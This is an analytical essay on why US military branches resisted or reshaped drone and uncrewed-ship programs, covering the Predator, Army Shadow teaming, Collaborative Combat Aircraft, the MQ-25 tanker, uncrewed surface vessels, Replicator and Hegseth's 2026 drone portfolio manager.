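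The other belief is that Americans will stop supporting a war if too many of their troops die. Officers came home from Vietnam with this belief, and it made weapons that kept people out of danger attractive. Macdonald said it lasted better than Marshall's belief because officers had lived through the events behind it, while they had to be taught about military revolutions. It may still be wrong, or at least too simple. In the Hoover Institution's summary of the launch, Schneider says that Americans dislike casualties when they expect to lose a war or do not believe in it, but that the evidence for a general aversion is unclear.

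The two beliefs lead people to want different weapons. Someone preparing for a revolution in long-range warfare might buy missiles and the sensors to aim them, while someone trying to protect troops in a long war against insurgents would have more use for a drone that can watch a road all day. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States fought long wars against insurgents and bought many such drones.

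Armed drones rarely become permanent programs. Michael Horowitz, who moderated the launch, said that before the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft became one in fiscal year 2024, the most recent had been the Reaper, almost 20 years earlier, and that the Navy had never had one. Schneider attributed the Navy's record partly to its internal contests, which leave its officers less interested in what the other services are doing. She expected the Marine Corps to be the first to build a "robot army", because Marines take pride in being the best at any mission and so are less attached to a particular machine. The Navy controls much of their money, however, which makes this harder.

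Reviewers accept that identity matters but dispute how much it explains. Reviewing *The Hand Behind Unmanned* in Strategic Studies Quarterly, Wes Hutto finds the causal story ambiguous. Schneider and Macdonald give a large role to individual champions, but the champions seem to succeed only when a war creates demand for the systems they promote. Rhodes thinks the book includes too little about that demand. The Predator was not especially advanced, but it could stay over a target longer than crewed aircraft could, and commanders wanted that endurance.

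Robert Coventry raises a different objection in the CIA's journal, Studies in Intelligence (2026). He points out that the book hardly discusses the CIA, even though the agency pioneered the Predator. This is a serious gap because the CIA could help test the book's argument about organisational identity. If the CIA, with no fighter pilots to please, adopted the drone sooner than the Air Force and used it more freely, that would support Schneider and Macdonald. If it hesitated for the same reasons as the Air Force, identity would look less important.

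Identity, like other cultural explanations, can also fit either outcome. The Air Force's love of flying predicts that it will reject drones, while its insecurity predicts that it will take them before another service does. To choose between these predictions, Schneider proposes that the Air Force accepts a machine that doesn't suit its identity when another service might otherwise control it. That makes the claim testable, but it also concedes a good deal to Coté and Sapolsky, who treat competition between services as the main explanation.

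### The Predator and its pilots

Unusually, General Atomics developed the Predator, a slow propeller-driven drone, largely without a push from the Defense Department. Proposals to put missiles on it met considerable resistance before September 2001. James Roche, then secretary of the Air Force, recalled that "two buildings fell over" and that arming the Predator suddenly seemed much less risky.

The Air Force went on to buy remotely piloted aircraft on a far greater scale than any other service. Schneider attributes this to its wish to control the mission and cites a precedent from the early missile age. The rocket scientist Theodore von Kármán recalled that the Air Force's advocates had called every type of missile a "pilotless aircraft" to keep the Army from getting the project.

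Civilian pressure also mattered. According to Grant, exasperated civilian leaders fired the heads of the Air Force in 2008, and the drone fleet then expanded. Defense Secretary Robert Gates publicly attributed the firings to the service's handling of nuclear weapons, so the dispute over drones was at most one cause.

The Air Force reshaped the work around pilots once it had the drones. Scharre compared the Air Force's Predator with the Army's Gray Eagle, two aircraft that a layperson could hardly tell apart. An Air Force officer in a flight suit flew the Predator with a joystick from a mock cockpit. An enlisted soldier directed the Gray Eagle from a console, and the aircraft took off and landed by itself. The technology was nearly the same, so it can explain little of this difference.

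Air Force crews flew most drone missions from the United States, but the Army sent its operators to the war zone. It therefore needed about two more operators at home for each one deployed, so that they could take turns deploying. A 2011 Army study found that letting the operators at home fly some missions remotely would provide more surveillance at very low cost, but the Army did not do it. Scharre attributes this to soldiers seeing going to war as part of being a soldier. Army leaders also feared that if they operated drones as the Air Force did, they might have to hand them over to the Air Force.

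This comparison partly separates identity from career interest, since an operator's promotion probably did not depend on living in a tent near the front. The two are much harder to separate for Air Force pilots. As of 2014, every officer who had held the service's top post was a pilot, and all but two had come from fighters or bombers.

The Government Accountability Office reported in 2014 that drone pilots had been promoted at below-average rates. In 2019 it found that their rates had been generally similar to those of other pilots since 2013. The early gap may have arisen because promotion boards valued time in a cockpit. Or squadrons may have sent their weaker officers to drones, in which case the boards may have judged the records fairly. The later improvement shows that a service run by pilots can close such a gap, perhaps under outside pressure.

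Even a modest gap matters because it repeats at each rank. Suppose, purely for illustration, that fighter pilots have a 90 per cent chance of becoming a major, then a 75 per cent chance of becoming a lieutenant colonel and a 50 per cent chance of becoming a colonel. Suppose that drone pilots' chances are ten percentage points lower each time. The share who become colonels is then

fighter pilots: 0.90 × 0.75 × 0.50 ≈ 0.34

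drone pilots: 0.80 × 0.65 × 0.40 ≈ 0.21.

Drone pilots would produce nearly 40 per cent fewer colonels from a group of the same size. That would leave fewer of them to sit on the next promotion boards or argue for drones in budget meetings, which is why Rosen considers a promotion pathway so important. Equal promotion rates since 2013 would stop the gap from growing, but officers who missed promotion in 2008 would still be missing from the senior ranks years later.

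### Helicopter pilots and the Shadow

US Army Aviation, the branch that flies the Army's helicopters, began pairing them with drones in Iraq in 2006, when a unit called Task Force ODIN teamed drones with Apache attack helicopters. The brigade's commander estimated that missions succeeded 80 per cent of the time when the aircraft worked alone and up to 95 per cent when they worked together, according to Steckler, a former Army aviation officer. If he was right, pairing prevented up to three in four failures. The commander was judging his own unit without a controlled trial, but an Apache pilot who took part also thought he was seeing "the future of warfare".

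ODIN's crews used armed or unarmed drones, depending on the mission. Some drones kept watch continuously, and others relayed radio messages beyond the line of sight. The unit kept changing its hardware and software as it learned.

In 2014 the Army began experimenting with helicopters and drones under one command, but with a narrower purpose. It was retiring the OH-58, a Vietnam-era scout helicopter, and wanted a stopgap. It chose the Shadow, a reconnaissance drone it already owned, which an Apache pilot could take over in flight. The drone would look for and mark targets while the helicopter fired from behind cover. An officer in the first squadron to deploy this way said the aim was to give Shadow operators a "gun pilot mentality".

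The Army spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the Shadow drone project and stayed with it until 2025. Helicopter pilots could accept the drone because it left their jobs intact. Major General Michael Lundy, who led the Army's aviation centre, described the limit of that acceptance in 2016. He said the Army already had thousands of drones and warned, "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms."

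The Shadow was poorly suited to its new role. It was slow to launch and could not fly in wind and rain that an Apache could handle. Its link to the helicopter's cockpit worked badly, and Apache crews were already busy with their own sensors. A former Shadow operator told Steckler that infantry units had treated the drone as a "valued asset" for reconnaissance, while aviation units saw it as "just a liability".

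The pilots who left their Shadows at home had good reasons, but Army leaders kept praising the project. In 2021 the Army named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing. The Army was still publishing papers on the pairing's benefits in 2024, months after announcing that the program would end.

People who write about military conservatism tend to look for good machines that a branch rejected. The Shadow suggests they should also look for poor ones that a branch kept because they threatened nobody. Keeping a poor machine can be harder to notice as a mistake, since the branch appears to be innovating.

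### Fighter pilots and uncrewed wingmen

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters. They are meant to fly themselves and carry out strikes, reconnaissance and jamming with little direction from the fighter's pilot. The Air Force calls them semi-autonomous.

On 17 June 2026 the Air Force ordered two of the program's designs into production, the FQ-42 from General Atomics and the FQ-44 from Anduril. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* reports that the companies will together build at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. Each should cost less than about $30 million, a third of the price of an F-35 fighter. An FQ-42 prototype had crashed shortly after takeoff in April, and test flights of that design stopped for about six weeks until engineers changed the software.

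The Air Force is buying the aircraft separately from the software that flies the missions. Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are competing to supply the software, and the service plans to choose one of them in summer 2027.

By September the Air Force wanted at least 500 of the aircraft by 2032, and 500 other drones to succeed the Reaper, according to Trevithick (2026) in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*. Army Recognition's *US Air Force to purchase 150 Collaborative Combat Aircraft by 2031* puts the wingman program's funding at $891 million in fiscal year 2026 and the request for 2027 at $1.431 billion, an increase of about 60 per cent, so the program is not short of money.

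Fighter pilots will direct the Air Force's combat drones. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) describes an F-22 pilot giving an FQ-44 high-level orders as an airborne "quarterback". In a later test, reported on 1 December in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026), an FQ-42 fired an air-to-air missile from its internal weapons bay at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. Scharre had found air-to-air combat closed to drones twelve years earlier, and the mission has now opened to one that works for a fighter pilot.

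Schneider said at her book launch that robots would have a better chance in the Air Force if a pilot in a crewed aircraft controlled them. Her remark fits what followed, but it hardly counts as a prediction because the Air Force had already designed the program that way. Supporters of the design can also argue that it has a military advantage, since a pilot flying nearby can stay in contact over a short radio link, which would be harder to jam than a link to a distant ground station.

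The Air Force is creating a unit to keep its new Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) ready for combat, with Beale Air Force Base in California as the preferred location. A spokesperson said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New CCA Unit at Beale Won’t Be ‘Schoolhouse’ to Teach Pilots* that the unit would need "an order of magnitude" fewer people than a traditional drone squadron. That would save staff, but it also means few posts for drone specialists, and so few future colonels whose careers depend on the aircraft. Lieutenant General David Harris, a senior Air Force planner, had earlier called the manpower questions a work in progress, according to the magazine's *Will Unmanned Collaborative Combat Aircraft Mean Airmen Need New AFSCs?* (AFSCs are Air Force specialty codes, the service's job categories).

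A Predator squadron gave its officers something to command, even if other pilots looked down on it. Unless the Air Force creates a specialty for the new jets, the officers who know them best will be fighter pilots. They may use the jets very well as wingmen, but they would gain little from finding out that the jets fight better alone.

### Were the pilots right on technical grounds?

Pilots who resist drones usually give technical reasons, which are often good. Remotely piloted aircraft suited wars against enemies with weak air defences. Schneider herself argues that spending on them after 2001 took money from long-range missiles and other systems that would be more useful against China. An Air Force officer who called the Predator a distraction in 2005 might have been protecting the fighter branch, but also had a reasonable argument.

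Pilots' motives for objecting to a system are hard to observe, but they should affect how pilots behave. A pilot with a technical objection should want money spent on the fault, and should drop the objection once engineers have fixed it. A pilot who is protecting a job has less reason to want the fault fixed.

Multi-aircraft control, in which one person directs several drones, is a rough test of whether pilots' identity affects what the Air Force accepts. Operators in early Air Force experiments were frustrated by poor screens and too many tasks, which was a sound reason not to use the system as it was. But the Air Force then classed better controls as an "unfunded requirement". In 2010 Gates directed nearly $50 million to the problem, and Scharre wrote in 2014 that the service had not complied. Meanwhile, the Army was about to introduce a station from which one operator could control two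 Gray Eagles. The Army could do this because it had automated more of the flying, which Air Force pilots had preferred to do themselves. The Air Force had a real technical problem, but its pilots' preference was partly responsible for it.

The evidence from the Shadow is more mixed. Its crews had technical reasons to leave it behind, but a branch that cared mainly about performance would have replaced it with a drone designed to reduce a pilot's workload.

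Officers can also be reluctant to use a system that does not threaten their jobs. Steckler describes a US warship captain who postponed an AI-based software update in 2024, while the Navy was fighting Houthi forces from Yemen, because of doubts about using the system in combat. Steckler blames missing doctrine and training, but a simpler explanation is that people are reluctant to try new software while under missile attack.

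In *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026), Kendall argues that simulations and exercises will be key to building trust between operators and the uncrewed jets. If pilots' doubts are mostly technical, they should shrink as the aircraft perform well in these exercises. Self-interest becomes the better explanation if the doubts persist only among those whose jobs the aircraft could take.

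Scharre cites psychological research on "identity-protective cognition", the tendency to dismiss information that would set a person against their own group. A pilot may sincerely believe that a drone is unsafe, but hold that belief because other pilots do. Asking officers whether they trust autonomous weapons would therefore not show how much their branch shapes their answers. A better survey would give officers from several branches the same description of a drone, with the same reliability figures, and vary only whose job it would take over. Cadets who have not yet joined a branch would make a useful comparison, since they have less of a career and group identity to protect.

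The fighter pilots' current worry looks mostly technical. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition official, warned in December 2026 that operators already face an overwhelming mental load and that the new uncrewed jets could drown them in data. *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that proposals have ranged from three to eight uncrewed jets per crewed fighter. Cropsey wants tools that simplify pilots' decisions, which suggests he wants the program to work.

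The workload still comes from giving control of the drones to someone who is also flying a fighter. An F-22 has only one seat, and if its pilot cannot keep track of eight drones in a fight, the Air Force can assign fewer, hand some to a controller elsewhere, or give them more autonomy. The last option would keep a fighter pilot formally in charge but leave the pilot less time to judge each attack.

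## How requirements and budgets change what a system is for

Officers who want an uncrewed system to assist them rather than replace them can often get their way by shaping its requirements. Suppose Navy fighter pilots help write the requirements for an uncrewed attack jet. A short range would keep it from reaching distant targets, and a small payload would let it photograph targets but not destroy them. If the pilots leave out survivability, the ability to avoid or withstand enemy fire, commanders can use the jet only where the enemy has few air defences. Each choice may also make the jet cheaper, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the pilots wanted to save money or protect their own role.

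Adding requirements can also weaken the case for a system. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026) explains that an uncrewed ship can cost less than a crewed one because its designers leave out the spaces and equipment that people aboard need. If surface officers insist on room for a small crew, part of that saving disappears.

Budget officials can repeatedly postpone a purchase by two years while the program still appears in every plan. They can also pay for a prototype without creating a program of record, so no money is available when the trials end. In 2014 Scharre noted that numerous Pentagon documents praised uncrewed systems but very little money backed them. Only about 5 percent of spending on research, development and procurement went to such systems.

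### From strike aircraft to tanker

In 1999 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, proposed that the Navy develop an uncrewed combat aircraft for its carriers. Congress liked the idea and soon set a goal that a third of the military's deep-strike aircraft should be uncrewed. But Grant calls the aircraft "a system in search of a mission", saying the Navy had no definite military problem for it to solve.

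The mission then kept changing. The table follows the Congressional Research Service's *History of the Navy UCLASS Program Requirements* (2015) up to 2013 and adds the later switch to refuelling.

| Date | What the aircraft was for | Where it would work |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Scouting ahead of crewed attack aircraft | Defended airspace |
| 2003 | Strike, attacks on air defences, jamming and surveillance | Deep inside enemy territory |
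| 2006 | Strike, attacks on air defences and surveillance | High-threat areas |
| 2011 | Surveillance and precision strike | Highly contested airspace |
| 2013 | Surveillance and counter-terrorism, with a light strike capability | Uncontested or lightly defended airspace |
| 2016 | Refuelling crewed fighters | About 500 nautical miles from the carrier |

The ambitious requirement of 2003 came from the defense secretary's staff, who had merged the Navy's project with a similar one in the Air Force. They wanted an aircraft that could carry 4,500 pounds and fight 1,500 nautical miles from its base. In 2006 Pentagon leaders ended the joint program and told the Navy to develop a long-range aircraft for carriers.

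Northrop Grumman won a $635.8 million contract in August 2007 to demonstrate that such an aircraft could operate from a ship. Its X-47B, a tailless jet, first flew in February 2011. In May 2013 it took off by catapult from the carrier *George H.W. Bush*, and in July it landed on the ship. On a later flight it detected a fault in its navigation system and diverted to an airfield ashore, as designed. In April 2015 an X-47B refuelled in flight on its own. Three months later the Navy put both of its X-47Bs into storage, having spent more than $1.4 billion on the demonstration.

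The Navy had meant to turn this work into an operational aircraft through the Unmanned Carrier-Launched Airborne Surveillance and Strike (UCLASS) program. In June 2011 the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a board of senior officers that then approved major requirements, endorsed an aircraft that could survive in defended airspace and carry out precision strikes. In December 2012, seven months before the carrier landing, the council instead called for an aircraft mainly for surveillance in airspace where the enemy posed little threat, and made affordability the top priority. Building enough aircraft to keep one patrol going 600 nautical miles from the ship could cost no more than $150 million.

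Rear Admiral Mathias Winter, who oversaw the Navy's uncrewed aviation programs, said the design would leave room to adapt the aircraft for more dangerous airspace. Many in the dispute doubted that, because an aircraft built for long flights gives up some stealth and weapons capacity.

Winter had the support of Admiral James Winnefeld, a former fighter pilot who chaired the council as vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Sean Stackley, the Navy's civilian head of acquisition. The Navy staff's aviation requirements office also favoured the surveillance aircraft. Navy Secretary Ray Mabus wanted a strike aircraft, as did Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work and Admiral Jonathan Greenert, a submariner who was the Navy's top officer. Their allies in Congress included Senator John McCain, who wrote to the defense secretary in March 2015 that the aircraft must perform "a broad range of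 missions in contested environments". Congress doubled the program's budget in the 2016 defense authorization act to push the Navy towards a strike aircraft.

In the fiscal 2017 budget, the Pentagon and Congress removed all the UCLASS money and paid for a carrier-based tanker instead, so neither camp got the aircraft it wanted. Boeing won the tanker contract in 2018 for what became the MQ-25 Stingray.

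The first developmental MQ-25 flew in April 2026, about five years later than the Navy first planned. The Navy approved production in May, and in September it awarded Boeing $562 million for three aircraft and for parts that take a long time to make for three more. Seapower's *Navy Awards First Production Contract for MQ-25A Stingray* (2026) puts the first deliveries in 2029. The Pentagon expects the tanker to be ready for initial operations that year, four years behind the first schedule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *MQ-25 Stingray* (2026). The whole program of 76 aircraft, nine of them for testing and development, should cost $19.4 billion, or $255.8 million an aircraft. The 2029 date may slip, since the Government Accountability Office has warned that testing could lead to design changes (Army Times, 2026).

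The Navy has meanwhile revived the idea of flying combat drones from carriers. Klare (2025), in *Pentagon Pursues 'High-Low' Approach to Drone Procurement*, reports that the Navy hired four companies to sketch an autonomous plane for this role. Like the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, it would accompany crewed fighters.

### Did the aviators do it?

Some naval aviators think their own community ended the strike aircraft. Captain Edward McCabe, who flew patrol planes, told Grant that naval aviators had fought the X-47 and UCLASS until they went away. Captain Markus Gudmundsson traced part of the motive to carrier landings. Pilots are graded on every landing and take great pride in a skill few people have, which looks less special when a drone can land by itself.

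Captain Michael Wallace, who had commanded a carrier air wing, disagreed. He said pilots found the technology exciting and would have welcomed a drone that took on dangerous air defences, but nobody had convincingly explained to them how to use these aircraft. He recalled that air wings over Iraq and Afghanistan were glad to receive video in their cockpits from Air Force drones. That example is weak evidence, because the video helped pilots do their own work without threatening anyone's job.

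These are a few officers' recollections from years later. The aviation office's other purchasing plans are better evidence. The Navy was planning a new crewed fighter, and Grant cites a 2014 USNI News report that officials had weakened the UCLASS requirement to protect the fighter. An office responsible for fighters had a good reason to prefer a drone that could not do a fighter's job. Still, a person's former branch didn't reliably predict their position. McCain had flown attack aircraft from carriers, and he pressed for the strike drone.

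Cost is the official explanation for the 2012 change. A Pentagon official responsible for uncrewed systems attributed the loss of strike capability to tight budgets, and the Navy did face years of unstable funding. But if money had been the only obstacle, the extra money from Congress should have shifted the Navy's position a little. The Navy could fairly answer that one year of extra money does not pay for a fleet that has to last for decades, and that an authorization act sets spending limits but does not provide the money. The tanker has not been cheap either, although its price of $255.8 million includes development, which the $150 million limit of 2012 did not.

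The technical risk was also real. The X-47B had shown that a drone could operate from a carrier, but not that it could survive and find targets over a defended coast. Northrop Grumman had left the stealth coating and some important mission systems off the first aircraft to concentrate on the ship trials. A tanker avoids most of these difficulties. A carrier also has little space for another aircraft's spare parts and mechanics, so a new type has to be useful enough to justify leaving something else ashore.

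The Navy did need tankers, because it had been using Super Hornets, its main strike fighters, to refuel other Super Hornets. Lobeda (2026), in *Navy's MQ-25A Stingray secures Milestone C approval*, writes that the drone will free these fighters for strike missions and preserve their service life. Suppose an air wing uses eight of its 40 Super Hornets as tankers. If MQ-25s took over all the refuelling, the number available to fight would rise from 32 to 40, a 25 per cent increase without any new fighters. However, the Navy wants each MQ-25 to deliver at least 14,000 pounds of fuel at 500 nautical miles, which is about what a Super Hornet can deliver and less than older Navy tankers could.

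The tanker shortage cannot explain the 2012 decision, because the council replaced strike with surveillance, not refuelling. Together, the shortage and the budget explain fairly well why the Navy bought a tanker in 2016, but less well why it had already given up on strike. Branch interest probably contributed to that earlier decision, as did the lack of any agreed plan for using a strike drone.

The strike drone and the tanker were both meant to address the limited range of carrier fighters. A long-range strike drone could have flown to the target itself, while a tanker refuels piloted fighters so they can reach it. The choice also affects safety rules, because a tanker does not select targets. The Navy will learn from the MQ-25 how to operate a drone on a crowded flight deck, but almost nothing about human control over an attack.

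The tanker's friendly reception did not lead to stricter testing either. In 2022 the Navy decided it could base the production decision on flights by a Boeing-owned prototype. The Pentagon's independent operational testing office, DOT&E, calls that evidence inadequate in *MQ-25® Stingray Carrier Based Unmanned Aerial System (CBUAS)*. The prototype had a different fuel system and internal structure, and Boeing had flown it from its own ground station rather than the one the fleet would use. When the Navy approved production in 2026, a developmental aircraft had been flying for about a month.

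### Ships with nobody aboard to fix the engine

Congress was more demanding about uncrewed ships. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea Vehicles* (2024) describes the two kinds the Navy wanted. The large one would be 200 to 300 feet long and could carry 16 to 32 missile tubes. The medium one would at first carry sensors and jamming equipment. Both would leave from a pier and cross an ocean, on missions the Navy might otherwise give to crewed ships.

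When the congressional defense committees considered the budgets for fiscal years 2020 to 2022, they doubted that the Navy had allowed enough time to develop the technology or work out how to use it, especially for the large vessel. They addressed these concerns in legislation. The Navy reorganised the program to comply, making land tests of the engines and related machinery a central part of the new plan and doing more of this work before it started building the ships in series. Members of Congress also questioned whether the software was mature enough for a ship to operate by itself.

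Engines matter so much because nobody is there to repair them. Suppose that a ship's machinery has a fault needing human hands once every 1,000 hours on average, and that such faults arrive at random. The Navy has said it wants uncrewed vessels that can deploy for weeks. The chance that the ship gets through 30 days, or 720 hours, without a fault is

e^(−720/1,000) ≈ 0.49.

A crewed destroyer with the same machinery would have engineers to deal with the fault. The uncrewed ship would be left drifting, perhaps with missiles aboard, on about half of its month-long voyages. To have a 90 per cent chance of finishing the month, it would need machinery that ran for an average of about 6,800 hours between faults, nearly seven times as long. These numbers are invented, but they show why the Navy could not simply use an engine that was good enough for a crewed ship.

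In its fiscal 2025 budget the Navy put off buying the first large vessel from 2025 to 2027. It said the delay would reduce the risk from settling the requirement, designing the ship and testing the machinery at the same time. It expected to pay $497.6 million for the first ship and about $330 million each for the next five. For the medium vessel it planned no operational purchases before 2030, only prototypes and "a decision in future budgets".

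Some members of Congress may have wanted safer ships, and others may have wanted to protect the crewed ships their constituents build. Whatever their motives, an engine that has run for a month on a test stand is more trustworthy. This is the best argument that budget fights can improve safety. A service that wants money has to produce evidence for people it does not command, and a sceptic with a selfish motive can be good at spotting what the evidence leaves out.

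The same demands can also help end a program, and the Navy never bought a production version of the large vessel. In 2025 it merged both programs into one, called the Modular Attack Surface Craft, which would carry weapons or sensors in containers. Admiral Daryl Caudle, who was about to become the Navy's top officer, blamed the large vessel's design, calling it "an exquisite single-mission vessel" and unaffordable, according to The Cipher Brief. His explanation is plausible given the price, but the two-year delay also gave opponents and accountants more time to examine the vessel.

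Inside Unmanned Systems' *Navy Cancels and Reboots its $2.1 Billion Drone Boat Rapid Procurement Program* reports that the Navy also cancelled the merged replacement program, seven months after its debut, although Congress had allocated $2.1 billion to it. In April 2026, Rebecca Gassler, who runs the Navy's robotics purchases, and Rear Admiral Derek Trinque, its director of surface warfare, told senators that industry's technology is mature enough for the Navy to stop paying for prototypes (Gassler and Trinque, 2026, *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*). Companies will demonstrate medium vessels at sea, and a company that succeeds can receive a production contract without further competition. The Navy hopes to have the first vessels in fiscal year 2027.

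A trial at sea is more realistic than running an engine on a stand, but its value depends heavily on its length. The hypothetical machinery that fails every 1,000 hours on average would get through a two-day demonstration about 95 per cent of the time, but would fail on about half of its month-long voyages. Companies that have spent their own money on a vessel will prefer a short trial, and a Navy in a hurry may too.

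The surface branch has also given these vessels a role that keeps its own ships in charge. Gassler and Trinque compare them to the Scouting Force of a century ago, the cruisers and destroyers that searched ahead of the American battle fleet. Uncrewed vessels will scout, screen and harass, while the "Main Battle Force" provides "the mass to finish the job". They leave room for weapons in containers, but argue that crewed ships are needed to keep control of the uncrewed vessels when an enemy is attacking communications. That is a sound military reason, but it is also one that surface officers would want to be true. A speaker at the same hearing complained of "some admirals that are opposing innovation" (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026).

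### Factories, shipyards and the 2027 budget

Contractors can have reasons both to support and to oppose autonomous systems. In 2020 the Navy paid six companies about $7 million each to study the large uncrewed vessel. They included shipbuilders in Pascagoula, Mississippi; Lockport, Louisiana; Marinette, Wisconsin; and Mobile, Alabama. Shipbuilders with orders for crewed warships could earn money from the new vessel, but they also had reason to worry because the Navy planned to buy it from the same account that pays for crewed ships. A yard might therefore support an uncrewed ship as an addition to the fleet but oppose it as a replacement for crewed ships.

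Boeing is in a more comfortable position because it also builds the Super Hornet, so it gains from the MQ-25, a tanker drone that keeps those fighters useful for longer. It opened a $200 million factory for the drone in Mascoutah, Illinois, in 2024, and Rolls-Royce makes the engines in Indianapolis. Members of Congress from these places have jobs to defend if someone proposes cancelling the MQ-25 to buy something cheaper.

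In July 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the services to treat small drones as "consumable commodities", more like ammunition than aircraft, and promised to approve hundreds of American products, as Klare describes. That could spread the work among many companies, including new ones. But a representative in Congress has less reason to fight for a local firm that sells a few thousand drones and may lose the next order than for a factory with years of work ahead of it.

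For fiscal year 2027 the Navy requested $1.75 billion for the MQ-25, including three aircraft. By August the main defense bills in both the House and the Senate matched the request. That money might have come at the expense of newer systems if budgets had been tight, but they were growing. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion for the Pentagon. It adds about $92 billion to the regular request for drones, defences against them, shipbuilding, munitions and other priorities. As long as the total grows this fast, Congress can pay for autonomous systems without taking much from the branches that dislike them, but it would face harder choices when growth stops.

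The type of funding can also affect whether a program survives. The committee criticises the Pentagon for moving core programs out of the annual budget and into one-time funding. Congress often misses its deadline and extends the previous year's budget, but the extension does not cover programs that depend on one-time money. The MQ-25 is fairly safe because the Navy requested all of its 2027 money through the annual process. An uncrewed program that relies on a single large grant could run out of money even if nobody in Congress or the Navy opposed it.

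Multiyear contracts protect a program even more. The Senate Appropriations Committee warns against them for weapons that "lack design maturity or proven production ability". This warning is sensible, because the government could otherwise commit itself to buying thousands of copies of a bad drone, but it also favours older weapons. The committee notes that such contracts can lock up a growing share of the budget, which leaves less for a new system once it works.

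The committee also wants the services to stop changing their requirements so dramatically from year to year. Companies that prepared bids for the Modular Attack Surface Craft would surely agree. But a rule that kept requirements stable would protect bad ones too. In 2013, it would have helped the officials who wanted a carrier drone that stayed away from defended airspace.

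## Offices and commands created outside the branches

A defense secretary who wants a drone that no branch will sponsor can order one of them to buy it, but that branch's officers can still redesign it for a different job, as happened to the Navy's strike aircraft. The secretary can instead create an organisation outside the branches and put someone in charge whose reputation depends on the drone.

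An office or command created outside the services needs several powers that the services normally hold. Suppose a new Pentagon office wants 5,000 small attack drones for the infantry. If it has no money of its own, it must ask the Army for some. If it has money but no authority to sign contracts, it must wait for Army contracting officers to sign them. With both, it can buy the drones, but the Army still decides whether to train anyone to use them and whether to promote those people. Even then, a commander can leave the drones out of the war plan. Since 2015 American leaders have given such organisations these powers one or two at a time.

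### From prototypes to Replicator

Defense Secretary Ash Carter opened the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) in Silicon Valley in 2015 to bring commercial technology into the military. Its staff pay companies for prototypes through contracts that avoid many of the usual purchasing rules. Within a year Carter had replaced its leaders and made it report directly to him. It later stopped reporting directly to the secretary, but resumed doing so in 2023.

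The Defense Innovation Unit could get a drone prototype quickly, but it usually depended on one of the armed services to buy it in quantity, and that service could leave the drone out of its next spending plan.

Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks tried to overcome this obstacle with Replicator, which she announced in August 2023. She aimed to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, to offset China's advantage in numbers. DIU managed much of the work. Hicks mostly picked systems that the services were already developing or buying, such as the Switchblade 600 loitering munition. This saved time and avoided some arguments, but it also meant that Replicator did little to help a drone that every branch had turned down.

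According to news reports in 2025, Replicator had delivered hundreds of systems by its August deadline. The reports described unreliable systems, high prices and slow production, so resistance from the branches explains at most part of the shortfall. The program had high-level attention for two years, but no permanent budget and no troops.

Its successor, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, began inside US Special Operations Command, and its work includes developing software for drone swarms. The group had received roughly $226 million before the Pentagon asked Congress for about $54 billion for it for fiscal year 2027, according to Inside Government Contracts. That is about 240 times as much, and nearly three-quarters of the $74 billion requested for all drones and defences against them. A small group could not spend that much without help from the services' contracting offices, so it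 mattered more who could give those offices orders.

### A manager for almost every drone

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created a new manager for drone programs in a memo dated 29 June 2026, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). The manager reports to Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg, and only Feinberg and Hegseth outrank the manager on drone purchases. Hegseth had already used the same arrangement for missile defence, submarines and a group of major Air Force weapons. According to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth creates autonomy czar to manage almost all drone efforts*, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, Michael Duffey, said the aim was to cut through bureaucracy.

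The manager can direct changes to the drone budgets that the services submit, and Feinberg settles any disputes. The manager also decides when a program may move to its next stage and can tell the services' contracting offices to put drones first. Hegseth also gave the manager authority over safety certification, oversight of operational testing and the power to halt fielding, so the official responsible for buying drones quickly also helps judge whether they are ready.

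The manager has less power over people. The office can hire despite Pentagon hiring freezes. It can also borrow staff from other organisations and contribute to their performance evaluations, but the borrowed staff still belong to the organisations that lent them. A Navy captain who spends two years there forcing unwelcome drones on the Navy will then go before a Navy promotion board. Hegseth gave the manager no authority over the use of forces in operations.

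Heads of Pentagon organisations, including the services, must coordinate with the manager before they discuss the covered drone programs with Congress. The rule makes it harder for officers who lose a budget argument to seek allies in Congress openly, which could weaken one of the branches' traditional defences. It cannot prevent private contact between legislators and officers. The services can also express their views through their civilian secretaries, who sit on the board that advises the manager.

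Hegseth did not name a manager at first. By October, Owen West had taken leave as DIU's director to run the office (Vincent, 2026, *Bonnie Evangelista to lead drone buying on Pentagon's new DRPM-UxS team*). Evangelista, the contracting specialist chosen to lead its drone buying, came from the civilian office that oversees special operations. Neither needs fighter pilots or ship captains to approve their next promotion, which is an advantage in this kind of work. That independence may also leave them with less knowledge of how a drone would fit into a squadron or a fleet.

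### Why the largest drones stayed outside

Inside Unmanned Systems' *Pentagon Consolidates Unmanned Systems Under New Portfolio Manager* lists four prominent programs that remained with the services: the MQ-25 tanker, the MQ-4 Triton (a large Navy surveillance aircraft), the Navy's medium uncrewed surface vessel, and the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft.

Hegseth's memo names only the surface vessel. The three aircraft fall outside the manager's authority because of two general rules. The manager controls aircraft only in the Pentagon's three lightest groups, up to about 1,300 pounds, and does not control current major defense acquisition programs, the legal category for the most expensive weapons.

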